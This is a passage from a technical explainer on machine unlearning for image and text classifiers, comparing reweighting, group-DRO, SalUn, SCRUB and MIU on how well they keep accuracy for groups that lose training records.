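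On all four datasets, reweighting keeps overall test accuracy within a point of plain retraining or better. On FairFace at 0.9, it also roughly halves the equalised odds difference, from 23.1 points after plain retraining to 11.9. Reweighting still works when several groups lose records. When half of the records in nine FairFace groups were deleted, it raised the groups' pooled accuracy from 60.4% to 71.8%, close to the original 72.5%. With 25 groups, it raised pooled accuracy from 56.0% to 60.5%, compared with 62.2% originally.

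The method protects the groups that lost records, which may not include the worst group. At a ratio of 0.5 on FairFace, worst-group accuracy was 9.4% in the original model, 8.3% after plain retraining and 6.1% after reweighted retraining. With 63 groups, the lowest score probably comes from a small group and is noisy, so the decline may not be real. Still, the result shows that recovering the deleted group's accuracy does not guarantee that other groups keep theirs.

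### Giving every group an equal share

Reweighted retraining restores the original group imbalance. Waterbirds on land return to 1.17% of the training examples, which was too little to stop the network from learning the shortcut in the original training. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested giving every group the same share instead in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They did this either by sampling each group equally often, using weights proportional to $1/m_g$, or by subsampling, which cuts every group to the size of the smallest before training.

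Subsampling discards most of the full Waterbirds training set, keeping 56 pictures from each group, or 224 of 4,795. After a deletion of 50 waterbirds on land, it would keep only 24. But it is faster than equal sampling, taking about 5 minutes per pass instead of 33 in Idrissi and colleagues' tests, and it has another advantage in networks that can memorise their training data.

The simplest case is logistic regression on data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. Without regularisation (any technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely), training converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Only the points nearest to the boundary determine its position, so removing one of them can move it, but giving one ten times the weight doesn't. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar pattern in deep networks. When they allowed only weakly regularised models,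 worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points on average with equal sampling, but by only 1.5 with subsampling. With equal sampling, worst-group accuracy also tended to peak early in training and then fall.

The same mechanism may help to explain the Waterbirds results. After reweighted retraining at 0.5, the network correctly classifies 99% of the retained Waterbirds pictures but only 67% of the retained FairFace pictures. Weights can affect training more in FairFace because the network still makes many errors there. MultiNLI fits this explanation less well, since its model gets 95% of the retained records right and reweighting still recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. The Waterbirds results are probably due more to the tiny number of remaining waterbirds on land.

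### Group-DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group-DRO), from Sagawa and colleagues, does not fix the weights in advance. It minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\bar\ell_g(\theta).$$

Training on only the worst group at each moment would make the network jump between groups, so the algorithm shifts its attention gradually:

1. Give each of the $k$ groups a weight $q_g=1/k$.
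2. Pick a group at random, pick a training example from it, and compute the loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
4. Update the network with an ordinary gradient step multiplied by $q_g$.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with weights of 0.25, the step size is 0.1, and a waterbird on land has a loss of 2. The update multiplies its group's weight by $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$, which gives 0.29 after rescaling. If the group's loss stays high, its weight keeps growing. The weight doesn't depend directly on the group's share of the training set, so a deletion harms the group only by leaving fewer examples to learn from.

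Group-DRO depends on strong regularisation. A network that fits every training image has almost no training loss on any group, so the method has little basis for giving one group more weight than another. On CelebA with ordinary settings, Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% worst-group accuracy from both group-DRO and standard training. With a much stronger penalty on the size of the network's weights, group-DRO reached 86.7% and standard training 37.8%.

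They also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, with a constant $C$, because small groups overfit more. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. After a deletion this term would grow for the group that had shrunk, for example from $0.13C$ to $0.41C$ if waterbirds on land went from 56 pictures to six.

Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods on the full training sets, with the same amount of tuning for each. These are their worst-group accuracies in percent:

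| Dataset | Standard training | Equal sampling | Subsampling | Group-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |

Group-DRO is clearly better only on MultiNLI. The shortcut there is that words such as "never" suggest a contradiction, and few sentence pairs contain them. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing the groups is too strong a correction for a shortcut this mild.

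Standard training did surprisingly well for Idrissi and colleagues. They chose the settings and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, and that alone seems to explain much of why their worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 79.7%, almost twice the 41% that Sagawa and colleagues got.

### Which model should be the reference

Researchers judge an approximate unlearning method by how close it comes to a reference model. De Min and colleagues chose reweighted retraining as the reference over plain retraining and group-DRO. The table gives results in percent at a ratio of 0.5.

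| Dataset | Accuracy on | Original | Reweighted retraining | Group-DRO retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | deleted group (test) | 40.6 | 41.3 | 63.1 |
| | forget set | 41.9 | 39.7 | 67.4 |
| | whole test set | 95.9 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| Waterbirds | deleted group (test) | 56.6 | 51.6 | 83.1 |
| | forget set | 84.5 | 59.5 | 89.3 |
| | whole test set | 87.7 | 87.2 | 91.6 |
| FairFace | deleted group (test) | 71.2 | 69.6 | 57.4 |
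| | forget set | 79.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 |
| | whole test set | 57.2 | 56.7 | 51.4 |

De Min and colleagues mainly argue that reweighted retraining changes the model least. Someone who asks for deletion wants their data removed, and other users have no reason to expect a different classifier. Group-DRO changes the model much more. It raises accuracy on blond men by over 22 points, but on FairFace it lowers overall accuracy by 5.8 points and gives the deleted group slightly lower accuracy than plain retraining (57.4% against 58.7%). They attribute the FairFace results to the number of groups, since with 63 of them, concentrating on the worst few reduces accuracy on the rest.

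They also object that group-DRO makes it harder to check whether the data has been removed. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the retrained model is more accurate on the deleted pictures than the original model, which was trained on them. They ask whether an approximate method that raised forget-set accuracy from 70% to 80% would have forgotten anything.

This objection weakens once we compare accuracy on the forget set with accuracy on unseen pictures from the same group. On Waterbirds, the gap between the two shrinks from 28 percentage points in the original model to about six after retraining with group-DRO, and six points is fewer than two of the forget set's 28 pictures. The retrained model is better at recognising waterbirds on land in general, including those in the deleted pictures. De Min and colleagues treat similar accuracy on the forget set and unseen pictures as a sign of successful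 unlearning.

One argument against their choice is that the original model may not be worth preserving. The reference has only 41.3% accuracy on blond men. An approximate method that raised this to 80% would score about as badly on this measure as one that lowered it to 2%, since both are about 39 points from the reference. Much better models are possible. On CelebA, Park and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 89.0% for group-DRO and 91.4% for their own method, with average accuracy about two to four points below standard training. These figures come from a larger network, so a ResNet-18 might not reach them, but they suggest that the 63.1% from De Min and colleagues understates what group-DRO can do with proper tuning. De Min and colleagues consider it an advantage of reweighting that it needs no new tuning.

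*Unlearning Under Imbalance* (Orsingher, De Min and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from an overlapping team, sets a different target for models that answer questions about pictures of fictitious people. The ideal model forgets as much as a plainly retrained one and has a demographic parity difference of zero, meaning that it predicts an attribute such as wealth equally often for each demographic group. Zero is a sensible goal here because the team balanced the data so that wealth and similar attributes do not depend on demographics. It would be a poor goal on CelebA, where 24% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2% of the men, so a classifier that made no mistakes on that set would have a difference of 22 points.

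There is also a question of whether reweighted retraining counts as exact unlearning. Cianfarani and Cohen give a standard definition. For a training algorithm $\mathcal A$, a dataset $D$ and a record $z$, an unlearning algorithm $R$ is exact if

$$R(D,\mathcal A(D),z)\;\overset{d}{=}\;\mathcal A(D\setminus\{z\}),$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides produce the same models with the same probabilities. Plain retraining satisfies this by construction. Reweighted retraining doesn't quite, because its weights depend on $n_g$, which includes the deleted records. What carries over is one count per group, so the privacy cost is probably negligible unless a group is tiny. Equal sampling avoids even this, provided that the original model used it too, because its target shares never depend on who is in the data.

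The best solution is therefore to deal with the shortcut before any deletion request arrives. An organisation that trains its original model with equal sampling or group-DRO can repeat the same procedure on the retained set. That is exact unlearning, and it continues to protect small groups as far as the remaining records allow. A model that already relies on a shortcut needs more than one reference. Plain retraining is the right comparison for checking whether the records are gone. The original model's accuracy on each group is a reasonable minimum for the remaining users, and comparison with a well-tuned robust model shows how low that minimum is.

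## Editing a trained image classifier instead of retraining it

Approximate unlearning starts from the original model's weights, $\theta_o$, and adjusts them for a few passes over the data, which can be much faster than retraining. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18 in less than three minutes, while retraining took 43 minutes.

The original model still has all its accuracy on the group that is losing records. An edit doesn't have to rebuild that accuracy, but it could destroy it while removing the traces of the deleted records. De Min and colleagues compared three general methods that don't use group labels (L1-sparse, SalUn and SCRUB) with their own, Mutual Information-aware Machine Unlearning (MIU), which they designed to protect the group losing records.

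### L1-sparse: fine-tuning with a penalty on the weights

The simplest edit is fine-tuning, which here means continuing to train on the retained set only. A network gradually gets worse at records it no longer trains on, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, but this forgetting can be very incomplete. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, tried to delete one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes this way, and the fine-tuned model still recognised 77% of the deleted images. When they set 95% of the network's weights to zero before fine-tuning, it recognised 26%.

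Sparse networks therefore seem to forget more easily, so Jia and colleagues added pressure towards sparsity to the fine-tuning itself:

$$\theta_u=\arg\min_\theta\; L(\theta;D_r)+\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert_1.$$

Here $L(\theta;D_r)$ is the average cross-entropy loss on the retained set (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label), and $\lVert\theta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero at the same rate, whatever its size. Training on the retained records counteracts this pull for the weights needed to classify them, while weights that mattered mainly for the deleted records shrink.

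The penalty also damages weights that the model still needs, so its strength $\gamma$ should fall over time. With a constant $\gamma$, Jia and colleagues got 87.3% test accuracy after deleting a random tenth of CIFAR-10, compared with 94.4% for retraining. When $\gamma$ fell steadily to zero, they got 91.3%, and accuracy on the forget set came within 0.1 points of retraining. Their theoretical argument for sparsity applies to a different method, which raises the loss on a single deleted record, so the case for L1-sparse is mostly empirical.

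Fine-tuning on the retained set has the same problem as plain retraining, because the deleted group is now rarer. The L1 penalty may make this worse, since the few remaining members of a rare group have little influence on which weights recover. With half of the blond men in CelebA deleted, L1-sparse scored 30.4% on that group's test images, against 34.4% for plain retraining and 40.6% for the original model.

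### SalUn: false labels for the deleted records

SalUn trains the model to give wrong answers on the forget set, but changes only the weights that matter most for those records. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the forget set with respect to every weight of the original model.
2. Select the weights whose gradient is at least as large, in absolute value, as the median. This selects about half of them, and the rest stay fixed.
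3. Give each deleted record a random label $y'$ that differs from its true label $y$.
4. Train the selected weights to minimise

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in D_f,\;y'\neq y}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y')\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss on one record and $\alpha$ sets how much the retained records count.

Selecting which weights to change helps considerably when the deleted data is random. When Fan and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, training on false labels without selecting weights differed from retraining by an average of 7.2 points over four metrics, while SalUn, which does select them, differed by 1.2.

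The false labels are a problem when one group supplies all the deleted records and there are only two labels. A wrong label for a waterbird can only be "landbird", so the formula turns 28 pictures of waterbirds on land into 28 examples of landbirds on land. Deletion by retraining takes away 28 counterexamples to the shortcut. SalUn takes them away and then trains on them as extra evidence for the shortcut. (An implementation that picked at random from both labels would get half of them right and do less harm.)

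The results fit this account. On Waterbirds, SalUn lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land from 56.6% to 39.3%, ten points below plain retraining. On FairFace, where a false label can be any of eight other age bands, its accuracy on the deleted group was 60.3%, slightly above plain retraining.

### SCRUB: moving away from the original model's outputs

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, treat the original model as a teacher and the edited model as a student that should copy the teacher on the retained set and disagree with it on the forget set. They measure disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

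$$d(x;\theta)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x;\theta_o)\,\Vert\,p(x;\theta)\big).$$

Here $p(x;\theta)$ is the list of probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the labels. With $N_r$ retained and $N_f$ deleted records, SCRUB minimises

$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{D_r}d(x;\theta)+\frac{\beta}{N_r}\sum_{D_r}\ell(\theta;x,y)-\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{D_f}d(x;\theta).$$

Minimising everything at once made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates between a pass over the forget set that increases disagreement with the original model and a pass over the retained set that repairs the damage. It ends with several retained passes. De Min and colleagues ran ten passes and stopped the forget steps after three, five or seven. They gave the ordinary loss on the retained set a weight of 0.99 and the divergence from the original model only 0.001, so their version relies almost entirely on the labels to keep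 the other predictions stable.

SCRUB is designed to produce high error on the forget set. This can harm privacy, because unusually high error on a record can reveal that it was deleted. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore added an optional step called rewinding. They save the model after every pass, measure the final model's error on unseen examples like those in the forget set, and go back to the saved model whose error on the forget set is closest to that target. For Waterbirds, the unseen examples would be other waterbirds on land. But if the editing has lowered accuracy on the whole group, the target is too high.

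SCRUB's effect on a group depends on whether the original model classified the deleted records correctly. Suppose there are two labels, and the original model gave its most probable answer a probability of $p$, while the edited model now gives it $q$. The derivative of $d$ with respect to the log-odds of that answer is $q-p$, which is zero at the start, when the two models agree. If $p$ is 0.9, the derivative can reach 0.9 in size as $q$ falls towards 0, but only 0.1 as $q$ rises towards 1. The forget step therefore mostly pushes the edited model away from the original answer, and so towards the correct label when that answer was wrong.

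The original model misclassified 58% of the deleted images of blond men in CelebA but only about 15% of the deleted images of waterbirds on land. This difference may explain why SCRUB lowered the deleted group's test accuracy by five points on CelebA but 15 on Waterbirds.

### The three terms of MIU

MIU adds a measure of how much the model's features reveal about group membership. For features $Z$ and group $G$, their mutual information is

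$$I(Z;G)=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(z,g)}{p(z)\,p(g)}\right].$$

It is zero if knowing the features doesn't help to guess the group, and larger the more it helps. De Min and colleagues minimise a sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{L(\varphi,\theta;\tilde D_r)}_{\text{retaining}}+\underbrace{M(D_f;\psi,\theta)}_{\text{unlearning}}+\lambda\underbrace{\big(M(\tilde D_r;\psi,\theta)-M(\tilde D_r;\psi,\theta_o)\big)^2}_{\text{calibration}}.$$

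The weights of the feature extractor are $\theta$, and those of the final layer are $\varphi$. $\tilde D_r$ is the retained set, sampled so that every group appears as often as before the deletion, and $M$ is an estimate of the mutual information. The retaining term is ordinary training on the retained records. The unlearning term is meant to remove the link between the deleted records' features and their group, which includes both label and attribute. The calibration term keeps the total amount of group information in the retained records' features close to its original level.

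The calibration term compares a single number for the old features with a single number for the new ones. It doesn't compare accuracy group by group, so in principle a model could satisfy it while losing information about one group and gaining information about another. The term also preserves whatever group information supported the original shortcut, which fits De Min and colleagues' aim of leaving the original behaviour unchanged.

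For features with hundreds of dimensions, nobody can calculate $I(Z;G)$ directly. De Min and colleagues take their estimator from Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *MINE*. Mutual information is the KL divergence between two distributions, $P$ for true pairs of features and group and $Q$ for pairs in which the group comes from an unrelated record. A formula due to Donsker and Varadhan rewrites this divergence as a search over functions $T$:

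$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sup_T\;\mathbb E_P[T]-\log\mathbb E_Q\big[e^{T}\big].$$

Any particular $T$ gives a lower bound. MIU uses a small two-layer network $T_\psi$, which takes features and a group and returns a single score:

$$M(D;\psi,\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,g)\sim D}\,T_\psi(z,g)-\log\mathbb E_{(x,\bar g)\sim D}\,e^{T_\psi(z,\bar g)},\qquad z=f_\theta(x).$$

In the second expectation, $\bar g$ is the group of another record drawn independently from the same data. Training $\psi$ to increase $M$ makes the small network give high scores to true pairs and low scores to mismatched ones, which brings the bound closer to the true mutual information.

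### What the unlearning term really minimises

The main experiments delete records from only one group, so every record in the forget set has the same value of $G$. Because $G$ is constant, the mutual information between group and features is exactly zero before any unlearning, and there is nothing to minimise. This conclusion is derived from De Min and colleagues' formulas and pseudocode; they do not report it.

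Write $g_0$ for the deleted group. Since $g$ and $\bar g$ both equal $g_0$, the estimator on the forget set becomes

$$M(D_f)=\mathbb E\,T(z,g_0)-\log\mathbb E\,e^{T(z,g_0)}\le 0.$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. When the scores don't vary much, $M(D_f)$ is about minus half their variance. Minimising it would spread out the scores of the deleted pictures, and there is no obvious reason that should make a model forget them.

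The published pseudocode computes something else. It fits $T$ on the full training set, which contains all the groups, and it draws $\bar g$ uniformly from all $k$ groups. The quantity that the feature extractor then minimises is

$$U(\theta)=\mathbb E_{D_f}T(z,g_0)-\log\mathbb E_{D_f}\,A(z),\qquad A(z)=\frac1k\sum_{g}e^{T(z,g)}.$$

The scores can be turned into probabilities in the usual way, with $s_g(z)=e^{T(z,g)}/\sum_{g'}e^{T(z,g')}$. Substituting gives

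$$U(\theta)=\log k+\mathbb E_{D_f}\log s_{g_0}(z)+\Big[\mathbb E_{D_f}\log A(z)-\log\mathbb E_{D_f}A(z)\Big].$$

The term in brackets is never positive, and it is zero if $A(z)$ is the same for all the deleted pictures. A perfectly fitted $T$ meets this condition if its training also draws the mismatched groups uniformly. In that case, $s_g(z)$ is the true probability of group $g$ given the features. If training draws the groups at their natural frequencies, as in the written formula, $s_g(z)$ is the same probability corrected for how common each group is, and the term in brackets is not zero in general.

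Apart from the bracket, MIU therefore lowers the probability that a group classifier would assign a deleted picture to its own group. This is gradient ascent on the classifier's loss. For Waterbirds, with $k=4$, $U$ is about 1.36 when the classifier assigns a 97% probability to a picture showing a waterbird on land. It falls to zero at 25%, equivalent to a random guess, and to about −3.2 at 1%. Real mutual information cannot fall below zero, so minimising it would stop once the features carried no information about the group. $U$ has no such floor, so minimising it continues to push the features towards those of another group. Only the other two terms and the limited number of unlearning passes restrain this effect.

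De Min and colleagues offer a proof that minimising mutual information is equivalent to gradient ascent on a group classifier, which is close to what the pseudocode does. The proof doesn't work when the forget set contains only one group. It splits the classifier's loss into the uncertainty about the group given the features, $H(G\mid Z)$, and the classifier's error. It then freezes the classifier and assumes that raising its loss raises $H(G\mid Z)$. With a single group, $H(G\mid Z)$ is always zero, so the entire increase is classifier error. The features now mislead that particular classifier, but this doesn't mean they contain no group information.

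The derivation also gives no reason to expect this term to protect the deleted group. Features can stop looking like "waterbird on land" by losing information about the bird or about the background, and the term does not favor either. It also does not distinguish the 28 deleted pictures from other pictures of waterbirds on land, so it should affect both. If MIU keeps the group's accuracy, that is probably because of its other parts.

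### The schedule and its cost

MIU alternates its steps instead of minimising all three terms together. Each of the ten passes goes as follows:

1. Update the estimator $T_\psi$ on the full training set, with 100 gradient steps before the first pass and ten before each later one.
2. In the first five passes only, go through the forget set and lower the unlearning term.
3. Go through the retained set and lower the retaining and calibration terms together.

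The estimator keeps training on the records marked for deletion until the edit is finished, so an organisation can't erase them before then. With only ten steps per pass, the estimator may also lag behind the changing features.

MIU updates its estimator 190 times regardless of dataset size. De Min and colleagues estimate that the estimator multiplies running time by about 1.03 on CelebA and FairFace but by 1.8 on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, MIU's ten passes therefore take about as long as 18 ordinary passes, compared with 30 for full retraining. This saves fairly little time, because the dataset is small enough that retraining is quick anyway. On the larger datasets, MIU takes about a third as long as retraining.

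These figures exclude the search for good settings. De Min and colleagues tried values of 0, 1, 5 and 10 for the calibration weight $\lambda$. A value of 1 worked best on CelebA and FairFace, and 10 worked best on Waterbirds. They recommend 1 when in doubt. But they judged each value by how close the result came to reweighted retraining, and an organisation that edits a model to avoid retraining has no retrained model to compare with. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) tunes L1-sparse, SalUn and SCRUB using validation data, which is closer to what an organisation could do.

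### Results when half of a group is deleted

De Min and colleagues ran every method with and without reweighting. Reweighting adds almost no computation and works with any method that trains on the retained set. Each cell below gives accuracy on the forget set, then test accuracy on the deleted group, in percent. The image classifiers are ResNet-18s, and all figures are averages over three runs.

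| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | FairFace | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.9 / 40.6 | 84.5 / 56.6 | 79.0 / 71.2 | 81.8 / 59.3 |
| Plain retraining | 31.3 / 34.4 | 52.4 / 49.4 | 57.8 / 58.7 | 53.0 / 50.8 |
| Reweighted retraining | 39.7 / 41.3 | 59.5 / 51.6 | 69.3 / 69.6 | 59.8 / 58.8 |
| L1-sparse | 29.0 / 30.4 | 59.5 / 48.8 | 74.1 / 69.4 | 46.6 / 42.0 |
| SalUn | 29.3 / 30.6 | 50.0 / 39.3 | 66.6 / 60.3 | 36.5 / 35.1 |
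| SCRUB | 35.1 / 35.9 | 60.7 / 41.7 | 65.4 / 61.3 | 56.8 / 47.6 |
| MIU without reweighting | 36.3 / 36.3 | 53.6 / 53.8 | 74.7 / 66.1 | 60.3 / 55.6 |
| L1-sparse, reweighted | 37.3 / 34.8 | 64.3 / 53.7 | 72.9 / 67.0 | 55.4 / 49.2 |
| SalUn, reweighted | 42.9 / 41.1 | 47.6 / 39.0 | 69.8 / 63.7 | 54.3 / 51.9 |
| SCRUB, reweighted | 43.5 / 43.0 | 66.7 / 44.3 | 73.4 / 70.2 | 82.1 / 62.4 |
| MIU, reweighted | 43.2 / 41.3 | 54.8 / 53.7 | 71.6 / 70.3 | 67.0 / 56.6 |

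Without reweighting, MIU has the best accuracy on the deleted group on every dataset except FairFace, where L1-sparse does better. MIU leads SCRUB by 12 points on Waterbirds and by 0.4 points on CelebA, where the difference is too small to be meaningful given the variation between runs.

Reweighting raises SCRUB's accuracy on the deleted group by seven points on CelebA, to 43.0%, and by nine points on FairFace, to 70.2%. This is about the same as reweighted MIU, which reaches 41.3% and 70.3%. An organisation with a large image dataset could therefore protect the group's accuracy equally well by adding reweighting to a general unlearning method.

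On Waterbirds the pattern is reversed. Reweighting barely changes MIU's accuracy on the deleted group (53.8% without it, 53.7% with it), and reweighted SCRUB is still nine points behind. MIU also does better when the two numbers in each cell are considered together. SCRUB lowers accuracy on new pictures of waterbirds on land by 15 points, yet its accuracy is still 19 points higher on the deleted pictures than on new ones, so it harms the group without fully removing the effect of training on those pictures. MIU's accuracy is almost the same on deleted and new pictures. This is the clearest result in MIU's favour, but the evidence is thin because it comes from 28 deleted pictures and three runs.

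De Min and colleagues summarise six metrics in one score, the average gap. A score of 100 means the model matches reweighted retraining on all six. The table gives the score without and then with reweighting.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | FairFace | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-sparse | 95.3, 97.4 | 94.4, 94.7 | 98.3, 97.3 | 90.1, 93.0 |
| SalUn | 95.3, 96.1 | 87.4, 85.8 | 97.1, 97.2 | 80.8, 95.9 |
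| SCRUB | 97.5, 98.6 | 93.9, 94.5 | 97.0, 98.7 | 95.3, 92.5 |
| MIU | 98.0, 99.0 | 95.3, 96.9 | 98.1, 98.7 | 95.8, 96.0 |

With reweighting, MIU beats the best other method by 0.4 points on CelebA, 2.2 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on MultiNLI, and it ties with SCRUB on FairFace. These margins look small partly because the score averages over metrics that hardly change. A ten-point error in the deleted group's accuracy would lower the score by only 1.7 if everything else were perfect. Still, the standard deviations on Waterbirds are 1.1 for L1-sparse and 1.6 for MIU, so even the largest lead could be due to chance.

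MIU also had the highest worst-group accuracy that De Min and colleagues report on FairFace, 16.3% compared with 9.4% for the original model. But this measure is noisy, and they don't report it for the three general methods.

### Which part of MIU does the work

De Min and colleagues switched off some of the parts to see what each contributes. Each cell again shows forget-set accuracy followed by accuracy on the deleted group.

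| Parts in use | CelebA | Waterbirds | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaining and unlearning | 35.5 / 35.4 | 47.6 / 51.1 | 63.1 / 59.2 |
| Retaining, unlearning and calibration | 36.3 / 36.3 | 53.6 / 53.8 | 74.7 / 66.1 |
| All three terms and reweighting | 43.2 / 41.3 | 54.8 / 53.7 | 71.6 / 70.3 |
| Unlearning and calibration only | 27.8 / 28.5 | 16.7 / 16.8 | 87.1 / 81.1 |

With only the retaining and unlearning terms, accuracy on the deleted group is within two points of plain retraining on all three datasets. That is decent for a quick edit, but it protects the group no better than plain retraining does, which agrees with the derivation above.

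Calibration then adds about one point on CelebA, three on Waterbirds and seven on FairFace. Reweighting adds five points on CelebA and four on FairFace, but doesn't seem to help on Waterbirds. Most of the protection on CelebA therefore comes from reweighting, while the two methods contribute comparable amounts on FairFace.

On FairFace, calibration raises forget-set accuracy by almost 12 points, compared with seven points on unseen members of the group. De Min and colleagues argue that the high forget-set accuracy comes from restoring the group's original performance and doesn't indicate poor unlearning, but that alone should raise both accuracies by about the same amount. The model ends up nearly nine points more accurate on the deleted pictures than on new ones, about the same difference as in the original model. This may be chance, since the group's accuracy varies by over four points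 between runs. Adding reweighting reduces the difference to about one point.

Without the retaining term, accuracy on Waterbirds drops to about 17% on deleted and new pictures alike, so the unlearning term seems to act on the whole group. On FairFace, removing the retaining term raises accuracy on the deleted group to 81%, ten points above the original model. Neither of the two remaining terms trains the final layer, so only the features changed in both cases. The opposite effects would make sense if the unlearning term pushes pictures away from their group without specifying whether the label or the attribute should change.

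De Min and colleagues conclude from the first row of the table that minimising mutual information can unlearn records. But fine-tuning already causes some forgetting, and L1-sparse, which never uses the forget set, lowers forget-set accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.5% to 59.5%. The paper doesn't report a run of MIU that keeps the retaining and calibration terms but drops the unlearning term, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the forgetting comes from that term.

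### Sentence pairs, larger deletions and several groups

On MultiNLI, reweighting isn't a safe addition to every method. Reweighted SCRUB has the best accuracy on the deleted group, at 62.4%, but its accuracy on the forget set is 82.1%, the same as before the deletion. It seems to have preserved accuracy on the group by forgetting very little. SalUn without reweighting averages 63.8% test accuracy with a standard deviation of 21 points, which suggests that one of its three runs failed completely. MIU is more stable, and reweighting changes its accuracy on the deleted group by only one point.

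MIU's results also show this problem. Reweighted MIU scores 67.0% on the deleted sentence pairs and 56.6% on new pairs from the same group. For reweighted retraining, the two scores differ by about a point at most.

The same difficulty appears in FairFace when 90% of the group is deleted. Reweighted retraining scores 53.9% on that group, because the remaining tenth of its records can't support higher accuracy. All four reweighted editing methods score higher, from 62.8% for SalUn to 69.8% for L1-sparse. They also score between 65.5% and 74.5% on the forget set, compared with 53.6% for reweighted retraining. Both approaches use the same retained data and weights, so the extra accuracy most likely comes from starting with a model that learned from the deleted records. When editing preserves a group's accuracy better than retraining does, there is reason to suspect that the removal is incomplete.

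De Min and colleagues recognise this risk. In a related test on two small FairFace groups, SCRUB kept 56% accuracy where retraining left 31%, which they interpret as a likely failure to unlearn. This difference also lowers SCRUB's score on their average gap metric. At this ratio, MIU scores 97.0 without reweighting and 94.9 with it, while L1-sparse without reweighting scores highest, at 97.7. But on CelebA and Waterbirds, reweighted MIU has the best score at every deletion ratio they tried. At 0.9 on Waterbirds, it scores 97.2 against 93.6 for reweighted SCRUB.

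When the forget set covers half of nine FairFace groups, reweighted MIU has the highest average gap, 99.0, followed by L1-sparse at 98.6. With 25 groups, L1-sparse without reweighting scores 98.7 and MIU 98.3, and reweighted MIU's accuracy on the affected groups is 57.6%, three percentage points lower than reweighted L1-sparse's. A forget set spread over so many groups is close to a random sample, which is one of the cases L1-sparse was designed for.

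### Group labels and later work

MIU needs a group label for every record, both for its estimator and for reweighting. Orsingher and colleagues, a team that overlaps with MIU's designers, have published the only direct successor so far. They call MIU the only earlier method for unbalanced deletion requests and criticise its need for group labels as highly impractical. Their own method, for vision-language models, works without group labels and doesn't use MIU's estimator. De Min and colleagues had already suggested discovering the groups from the data and then applying MIU or reweighting.

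The published results for MIU appear to come only from its designers. An independent replication would be most useful if it included the missing run without the unlearning term, because that version, with only reweighting, fine-tuning and calibration, would be simpler and would never train the classifier on the deleted records. Until then, reweighted fine-tuning is a sensible baseline for large image datasets. The case for MIU is strongest on small datasets like Waterbirds, where retraining also takes the least compute.

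## Deleting a group completely

At a deletion ratio of 1.0, reweighting can't protect the group, because none of its records are left to weight. Any accuracy the retrained model has on the group must come from what it learned from other groups.

The Waterbirds dataset shows why accuracy on a deleted group is hard to predict. Without the 56 waterbirds on land, every training picture with a land background shows a landbird, so a network could label all of these pictures "landbird" without making a training error. It may still learn to recognise some waterbirds on land from the waterbirds on water, but the 184 landbirds on water are the only remaining training pictures with a misleading background.

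### A part of a label or a label of its own

After a group is deleted from the training data, a classifier's accuracy on that group depends mostly on whether the group has its own label. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, tested this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images labelled with 100 classes and 20 broader superclasses. They trained one ResNet-18 to predict the class and another to predict the superclass, then retrained both without the pictures of boys and girls. The retrained class model classified 0% of those pictures correctly because it had no training examples labelled "boy" or "girl". The retrained superclass model still labelled 88.2% of them correctly as "people", a label it had learned from pictures of babies, men and women.

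Waterbirds on land are an example of the second case, since they are only part of the label "waterbird". The closest established research problem is subclass unlearning, which removes one subclass from a model that predicts superclasses. Terminology varies, and *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses "group forgetting" both for removing one kind of fish from the fish superclass and for removing 82 people from CelebA.

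Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, ran a standard version of this test on the CIFAR superclasses. Their method, SSD, measures how much each weight $\theta_i$ matters for the deleted records ($F_{f,i}$) and for the whole training set ($F_{D,i}$), using the average squared gradient. If $F_{f,i}$ is more than $\alpha$ times $F_{D,i}$, SSD shrinks the weight:

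$$\theta_i\leftarrow\min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F_{D,i}}{F_{f,i}},\,1\right)\theta_i.$$

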